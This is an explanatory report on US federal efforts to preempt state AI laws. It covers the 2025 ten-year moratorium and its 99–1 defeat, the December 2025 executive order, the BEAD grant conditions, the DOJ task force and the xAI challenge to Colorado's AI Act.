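# Federal preemption of state AI laws in the United States: the 2025 moratorium fight, the December 2025 executive order and the bills in Congress

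## What preemption is, and which state AI laws it would displace

Federal preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, through a ten-year ban in a budget bill, an executive order and several ordinary bills. As of late November 2026, none of the main federal moves against state AI laws was yet a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

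The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act against exploitative deepfake images, and the states have regulated much of the rest. In its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (August 2026), the law firm Epstein Becker Green called preemption unlikely in the near term and told companies to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks.

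### The state laws as they stand

Counts of state AI legislation vary by source. The legislative tracking firm MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 1,208 AI-related bills for 2025, of which 144 became law. By March 2026, the firm's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills in 45 states. The National Conference of State Legislatures had found a little over 800 by the same month, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Enactments are the better measure, since nearly nine in ten of the 2025 bills did not become law. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in 2026 by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

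The state laws that draw the most federal attention concern frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable models. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. All three cover models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The incident must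 also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and assess its internal controls. The auditor must explain each deviation, and within 30 days the company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version that the state Senate passed also bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result.

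The audit tests whether companies comply "with their own standards", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. Even so, it goes further than California would accept. Lawmakers there dropped an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, from the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

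A larger group of companies is subject to rules on automated decisions about people. The main example is a set of regulations under California's consumer privacy act. Businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions must comply from January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Engine, a start-up lobby, says in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* that the rules cover tools that "substantially replace" human judgment in finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, with duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unlawful differential treatment or impact by an automated decision system), but the state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. Brennen sees a "near total collapse" of such broad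 protections in this year's sessions.

Chatbots were the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most build on the statutes that California and New York passed in 2025, which require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Maine instead banned therapy chatbots outright, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports.

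Deepfake laws protect people against synthetic imitation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for instance, was written with AI imitations of musicians in mind. It extended the state's ban on exploiting a person's name or likeness without consent to cover their voice.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption, where the federal text says that it displaces state law, and implied preemption, which courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption is divided into field and conflict preemption. In all of these cases, courts treat Congress's purpose as the "ultimate touchstone."

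The federal pesticide statute has an express preemption clause, which forbids states to impose labeling or packaging requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. It also has a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that a preempting statute leaves alone. Under that clause, states may still regulate the sale and use of pesticides.

**Field preemption** applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate the subject at all, even with rules that agree with federal law. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law requiring foreigners to register with the state and carry a card, because Congress had already set up a complete registration scheme.

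Under **conflict preemption**, a state law is also invalid if nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda over a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court held that the suit would obstruct that policy.

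In *Geier*, the Court found implied preemption even though the auto safety statute had a savings clause for common law claims, so a similar clause in an AI bill might not preserve those claims. State laws get some protection from the presumption that Congress does not mean to override states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. But the Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, as Adkins and colleagues show, and lower courts disagree on whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. Which state laws a federal AI statute displaced would therefore depend largely on its exact wording and on later litigation.

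Preemptive statutes also differ in how much state law they displace. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones standing. Federal hazardous waste law, for example, expressly preserves state requirements more stringent than its own. Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule that states may not exceed, as with pesticide labels. A moratorium bans states from enacting or enforcing a class of laws for a set number of years, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The 2025 AI moratorium came without a federal rule. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who regretted the moratorium's defeat, told Reason that Congress still had "a job to do to establish a federal framework" (*Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

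A moratorium that only bars states from regulating AI is also hard to fit within preemption doctrine. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that a preemptive statute must regulate private actors and that Congress may not simply issue orders to state legislatures. A moratorium's defenders could answer that it gives AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules. The strength of that argument would depend largely on how the moratorium was drafted.

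An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not a president's instructions to his own staff. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick describes executive orders as "memos" to federal employees. The December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), acknowledges that the administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a national standard.

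An executive order can prompt lawsuits and regulations that may displace state law. The Justice Department can sue a state, and a court then decides whether the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state's rule. An agency can issue regulations, which preempt state law if Congress has given the agency the power to make them. Both routes need a basis in federal law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) concludes that without a federal standard inconsistent with a state's treatment of AI, "pre-emption is not an option".

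### Arguments for and against one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue first that complying with differing state laws is a burden. The December order describes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. An opinion piece in Fortune, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), argues that large technology companies can pay for legal teams in every jurisdiction, so state rules end up protecting the companies they were meant to restrain. It adds that Chinese companies work under one national framework.

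This argument is stronger for rules on chatbots and automated decisions, which differ from state to state and can reach quite small companies, than for the three frontier laws. The frontier laws have much the same thresholds, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) observes that neither the California nor the New York law is scoped to small developers. The three laws cover most of the companies that lead the competition with China, and for those companies the patchwork is so far small.

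Similar laws create a different problem, which is that a few large states can end up regulating the whole country. A company that sells one model everywhere tends to build it for the strictest state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concludes that California, New York and Illinois have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". Lawmakers in Illinois put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40 percent, Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. For supporters of the laws that reach is an achievement. For critics it means that voters in the other 47 states live under rules they had no part in making. (Illinois, for its part, has reserved AI regulation to the state and shut its own cities out.)

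The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, turns this complaint into a constitutional claim in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read that grant as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The firm argues that many state AI bills risk crossing that limit because the costs they impose far outside the state outweigh the benefits within it. Masnick doubts the theory and points out that if courts adopted it, Republican states' age verification and social media laws could be struck down along with Democratic states' AI laws.

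Opponents answer first that nothing would replace the displaced state laws. California state senator Josh Becker told The Markup in 2025 that "in the absence of a strong federal standard, states must retain the flexibility" to act. States are also quicker. Three have frontier safety laws, while Congress "has stalled", according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June. The older literature on federalism adds that states can try out different policies, and that pressure from state regulation makes Congress more responsive.

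Another reply is that uniformity should come from a federal floor, which states could exceed, rather than a ceiling on state rules. A floor would give every American the same minimum protection, including people in states that do not regulate AI. It would not give most companies the single set of rules they want, because any state could still set stricter ones and a national business would have to follow the strictest. Much of the dispute is over whether uniform protection matters more than uniform compliance. Masnick would prefer a single federal solution to piecemeal state rules but holds that only Congress can supply it.

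### What compliance costs

Much of the case for preemption rests on cost, but there is little good evidence about cost. California's automated-decision rules and the Illinois audit have yet to take effect, and most of the figures people cite come from models, surveys or European law.

The best documented cost estimate is California's own. Economists working for the state multiplied the hours a business would need by an hourly wage. For the automated-decision rules, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year, and 15 to 30 percent of first-year costs in each later year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) shows that the inputs are uncertain, since the hours for this part came from the economists' "own understanding" of the change in the rules. The total also covers much that is not AI regulation.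 Of about $3.4 billion in first-year costs for the whole package, cybersecurity audits made up $2 billion and automated decisions $835 million. After the agency narrowed the rules, its ten-year estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the agency expects the economic benefits to be larger than that.

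Rinehart thinks the official figures are too low. As a check, he asked three chatbots to answer as compliance officers. Claude and Grok estimated that the automated-decision rules would take 450 to 730 hours in the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 80 to 300, a spread that reflects the method more than the rules. His ten-year present value of $18 billion to $28 billion is also hard to reconcile with the state's inputs, on which it is based. Those inputs are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the nine later years, which add up to only $2 billion to $3 billion even before discounting.

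The nearest figure for frontier developers comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department's estimate works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. Industry groups called that far too low, but even the highest of Rinehart's chatbot estimates, 1,140 hours in the first year, is less than one full-time employee works in a year. An annual audit would add to that. Paperwork on this scale is hardly a barrier for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

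Business groups cite much larger numbers. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warn of up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030 if Colorado's original requirements applied nationwide. Their estimate applies a projected 1 percent fall in Colorado's productivity to the whole country, but Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. They also report that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting laws and that a third would scale back their use of AI under rules like Colorado's and California's. These figures reflect expectations, not actual costs. Their claim that California's rules burden 29.2 million small businesses in other states seems inconsistent with California's own assessment, which counted a total of 52,326 businesses under the privacy act. Another trade group, ACT | The App Association (2025),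 cites a finding that compliance makes up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system, but the figure comes from an EU-funded study, not from experience with any American law.

Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a paper on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, that covers 61 countries. After the law took effect, firms heavily exposed to EU markets saw profits fall by an average of 8 percent and sales by 2 percent. Small technology firms did worse, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. This supports the claim that start-ups bear more of the burden, but not the claim that one national rule would fix the problem, because the GDPR is itself a single rule for the whole EU.

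## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill and the 99–1 vote

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. Between May and July, the provision went from a direct ban on enforcement to a condition on broadband grants, and finally to a five-year compromise that lasted about a day.

### The House ban

Section 43201 of the House bill would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. The same section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the provision, quotes this wording in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*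 (2025). States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced new or existing ones until the ten years ended.

The definitions covered far more than chatbots. The bill defined an AI system as any data system, hardware or tool that used AI "in whole or in part". It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A credit-scoring formula would probably qualify, as would most tools covered by California's automated-decision rules.

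States could still have enforced laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up its adoption, general laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have prosecuted people under a criminal deepfake law but not collected civil penalties under a similar civil law. The exception for general laws had a drafting flaw. The text joined it with "and" to the exception for laws that promote AI, so on a literal reading a consumer protection statute survived only if its main purpose was to help AI. Courts might well have rejected that reading, and the last Senate version used "or" instead.

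The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, in a largely party-line vote (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favored the ban, had already told reporters he was unsure it could get through Senate procedure (Fortune, 2025).

### Why the Senate turned to broadband grants

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, short of the 60 votes an ordinary bill needs to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget, or if their effect is merely incidental to some other policy. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then rules based on advice from the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

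The House ban would almost certainly have failed this test. Barring states from enforcing their laws neither spends nor raises federal money, and the accompanying $500 million was for federal computers, not for the states. A grant condition is easier to defend as budgetary because it determines which states receive federal money. It also reduces the constitutional problem from *Murphy*, since a state can refuse a grant but not an order.

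Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the provision on June 5 as an amendment to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) allots each state a share and approves its spending plan. The state then pays internet providers ("subgrantees" in the statute) to build networks in poorly served areas. By June 2025 NTIA had "obligated," or legally committed, all the money to the states, but they still needed federal approval before using it to build networks. New rules that month also required them to run another round of bidding and submit final plans by September 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The states were counting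 on money they had not yet received, which gave the federal government leverage.

Cruz's June 5 text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure. It barred NTIA from committing money to any state that broke the moratorium and let the agency "deobligate", or take back, money it had already awarded. It also dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties. But the moratorium clause still applied to every "eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state, whether or not that state took any money. In *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that this was still a nationwide ban. It was right about the wording, because the text, which the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) prints in full, gave states no way to opt out.

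A revised draft renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and limited it to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared that draft over the weekend of June 21 but reopened her review a few days later. On June 27 she approved the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

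Companies could probably have sued to enforce the pause, because courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argue that a right for third parties to sue cannot be a necessary condition of a grant between the federal government and a state. The Senate parliamentarian does not seem to have ruled on this separate problem, which was still in the text on June 30.

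### How much money a state risked

Cruz described the pause as a condition of an optional $500 million program. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, said it put all $42.45 billion at risk. Who was right depends on the draft and on whether a state took the new money.

The draft that Cruz released on June 25 applied the pause to states to which NTIA obligated money after enactment. NTIA had already obligated the original BEAD funds, so Cruz argued that a state could decline the new money and keep enforcing its AI laws. But the draft's clawback clause let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from any state out of compliance, without specifying which funds. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, conclude that the clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered the whole program. A state that accepted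 any of the new $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could have lost its entire allocation.

Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that even states refusing the new money were at risk. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. Utah would have had to certify compliance in its BEAD reports even if it took none of the new money. The draft also blocked money for "any other subgrantee" of a state that was out of compliance, and no state had yet committed its funds to internet providers.

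The certification argument is weaker than the subgrantee argument, since a state outside the pause could presumably certify that it had broken no rule. The text supports the subgrantee argument, because the restriction covered money made available under "this section", which meant the whole BEAD statute. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the drafters could easily have cross-referenced the new $500 million appropriation if they meant only that money. Cantwell's reading of the June 25 draft was therefore at least arguable.

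The later text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), added that cross-reference. As worded, the pause, the certification and the clawback applied only to states that received some of the new money. But for a state that accepted, the clawback still covered "grant funds awarded", not just its share of the $500 million. Cruz's office did not deny this and told Broadband Breakfast that states could lose BEAD funding only if they took the extra money. If NTIA had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received less than $4 million and put $317 million at risk. A state that valued its AI laws seems to have had little reason to accept.

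Cantwell still feared that the Commerce Department would leave states no real choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have allocated the new money by formula and refused to approve the plan of any state that turned it down. Her fear rested more on how the department might act than on the bill's text, but there were grounds for it. Lutnick had written that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could do only if nearly every state joined. The Center for American Progress noted in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that his department had also revoked its approval of three states' final BEAD plans. McGrail (2026) reports in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that Trump, in his December 2025 executive order, directed NTIA to attach AI conditions to an estimated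 $21 billion of BEAD money.

### Supporters and opponents

Lutnick called the bill "non-negotiable for our national security". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden small companies. The Consumer Technology Association and the National Retail Federation said a pause would give Congress time to write national standards. The Information Technology Industry Council stressed the $500 million for infrastructure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* lists these statements alongside endorsements from the conservative groups Americans for Prosperity and Club for Growth. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported the moratorium, his spokesman told IAPP, although it would have suspended his state's AI Act.

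AI companies disagreed about using broadband money as leverage, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). One company that favored Cruz's approach said states would be more cautious about costly AI mandates "when they stand to lose federal grants for doing so". That argument seems inconsistent with Cruz's description of the program as voluntary.

The opposition crossed party lines. It included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. More than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter asking Congress to reject the provision, MeriTalk reports. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it.

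Opponents of the moratorium gave different reasons. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the Republican governors' letter, defended states' right to regulate AI. Parents of children who had died after online harms objected that no federal protection would replace the state laws. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, warned that one new dollar would expose a state's whole BEAD grant to clawback. Twenty-seven House Democrats argued on procedural grounds that the BEAD condition "plainly violates the Byrd rule" (Broadband Breakfast, *House Dems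 Don’t Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium*).

Opponents complained that nothing would replace the state laws, and the moratorium's text makes that complaint difficult to rebut. Supporters said Congress would use the time to set a national standard, but no version required Congress to pass one, gave it a deadline, or ended the pause early if it failed.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

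Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the leading Republican critic, wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause from ten years to five. Their amendment included an exception for "generally applicable" laws, and gave as examples laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the exception covered such laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

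Critics said these words could make the exceptions meaningless. Arnold and Bullock (2025) observed in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary on the amendment, that a comma separates the phrase from the list, which suggests that the phrase limits every item. They expected the ELVIS Act to fail the test because AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. Tennessee could have answered that its law forbids the misuse of a voice by any means, but it would have had to win that argument in court. More than 130 advocacy groups warned that states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome, but the amendment did not say who had to prove this, so that question would also have been litigated.

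In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell listed dozens of state laws and lawsuits at risk. Some of her examples fit the amendment's definitions poorly. She included a 1981 Arkansas robocall law, but a machine that only dials numbers from a list makes no prediction or recommendation. Others fit closely, including bans on rent-setting algorithms and laws that make companies disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot. Chatbot disclosure laws apply to AI by design, so a state could hardly present one as a general law.

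*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, rejected the criticism. It argued that the amendment merely spelled out an existing exemption for general laws, and that the more likely abuse was states disguising AI rules as general laws. That may be right about how states would behave, but it does not explain the burden test, which was not in Cruz's June 5 text and gave companies a new ground for challenging state laws.

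Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30, a day after agreeing to it. In a statement quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law.

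### The vote

The Senate reached the provision after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an overnight session on amendments. Cruz told colleagues that the deal would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment, which struck the whole section, by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and the amendment passed 99–1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

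The 99–1 count overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strip the provision, and by then a vote to keep it would only have put a senator on record against most Republican governors. Before the deal, the two sides were close to even. If all 47 Democrats voted together, they needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four as the most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn's support for the compromise left that group one vote short, and her return restored the majority. Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, also sponsored the amendment to strike. The opponents probably had the votes to win in the end, but only by a few.

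The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 later that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy. Republicans tried again in late 2025 through the annual defense bill.

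## The December 2025 executive order: lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium. Because an executive order cannot override state law by itself, this one directs federal agencies to act. The Justice Department must challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department must list objectionable laws and restrict broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must consider how federal rules might displace state ones.

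The order names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which Trump accuses of pushing AI models to "produce false results". A draft leaked in November also criticized California's frontier law, but the final order dropped that criticism. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) thought the deletion made action against the frontier laws "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain".

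### The Commerce Department's list

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws and those it would refer to the Justice Department. At a minimum, the evaluation had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally compel disclosures. The disclosure category could cover the frontier laws.

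Two other parts of the order depend on this list. A state loses eligibility for certain BEAD money only if the list includes one of its laws. Under the Federal Register text, the FCC has 90 days from the list's publication, not from the date of the order, to open a proceeding on AI disclosure. The Justice Department may challenge any state AI law that the attorney general considers unlawful, whether or not the list includes it. S&P Global Market Intelligence expected the list to guide lawsuits, but the department went to court without it.

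Commerce seems never to have published the list. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had not done so by April 29, seven weeks after the deadline. A November 29 Broadband Breakfast review of federal preemption efforts does not mention a list. Without one, the FCC's 90 days have not begun and no state can be ineligible for BEAD money under the order.

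### Conditions on federal grants

Section 5(a) concerns BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the estimated $21 billion that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Commerce had until March 11 to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order justifies this on the grounds that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks and the applications that rely on them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a transparency rule for AI companies would hardly stop an internet provider from laying cable.

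The main legal objection is that Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money and did not let the Commerce Department withhold it for unrelated reasons. The 2025 budget bill would have made the condition law, but the executive order imposes it without a vote of Congress, on money Congress had already allotted.

States won a similar dispute over transportation grants. The Transportation Department had required states to cooperate with immigration enforcement to receive the grants. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful because they exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions that the federal government can attach to grants.

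States would have a harder time challenging BEAD funding decisions. The program's statute exempts those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually strike down arbitrary agency action. It also requires courts to uphold them unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that these limits do not protect an agency that acts outside the statute altogether, but courts rarely accept that argument.

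Section 5(b) could affect much more money. It directs every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it can deny them to states with conflicting AI laws, or make those states promise not to enforce the laws while they receive the money. Discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. The review has no deadline. The legality of denying grants or adding conditions would depend on the wording of each grant program.

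Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to change what states do, since the prospect of losing money for years could deter a legislature even if the state would eventually win in court. But the pressure is greatest on small rural states, many of them conservative, because they need the money most. California and New York can afford to lose it and keep their frontier AI laws.

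### The AI Litigation Task Force

Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on January 9, 2026, a day early. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), made the associate attorney general vice chair and brought in the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. Under the memo, as under the order, the task force can challenge a state law on the grounds that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful".

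The interstate commerce argument, which a16z had made, is that some state AI laws burden the national market too heavily. It faces a serious obstacle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from closely confined pigs. Under *Ross*, a state law generally survives unless it purposely favors the state's own businesses over outsiders, which the frontier laws don't do because they treat developers the same wherever they are based.

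Challengers therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike still fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court used that test to strike down an Arizona requirement that companies pack locally grown cantaloupes inside the state. The requirement was meant to help Arizona's growers, and the Court distinguished it from safety laws, which states have long had more freedom to pass. To win under *Pike*, the Justice Department would probably have to persuade a judge that a frontier law does little for safety, a policy question that courts usually leave to legislatures under *Ross*. Challengers would have a much easier case against a state that exempted its own AI companies.

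The argument that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations is weak because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to contradict. Companies could also have brought such cases themselves, but Bullock knew of none against the best-known state laws when he wrote in December 2025.

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after Trump's instruction to agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its public announcements have been about crime, and it mainly handles cases such as AI-assisted fraud and misuse by foreign states. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. The new task force will also absorb the AI Litigation Task Force and its job of suing states, according to an October memo from the current attorney general,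 Todd Blanche, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*.

### *xAI v. Weiser*: Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required developers to disclose how they trained a system and what risks it carried, and businesses to assess its impact and tell the people affected. Legislators had postponed the act until June 30, 2026, after failing to agree on changes.

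xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser on April 9. It argued that the state's AI act violated free speech, due process and equal protection, and burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

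The department made only an equal protection argument. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join such cases if the attorney general certifies their public importance, and the judge allowed the department to join the same day. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the department's complaint does not mention effects on other states, and its press statement does not mention the AI Litigation Task Force.

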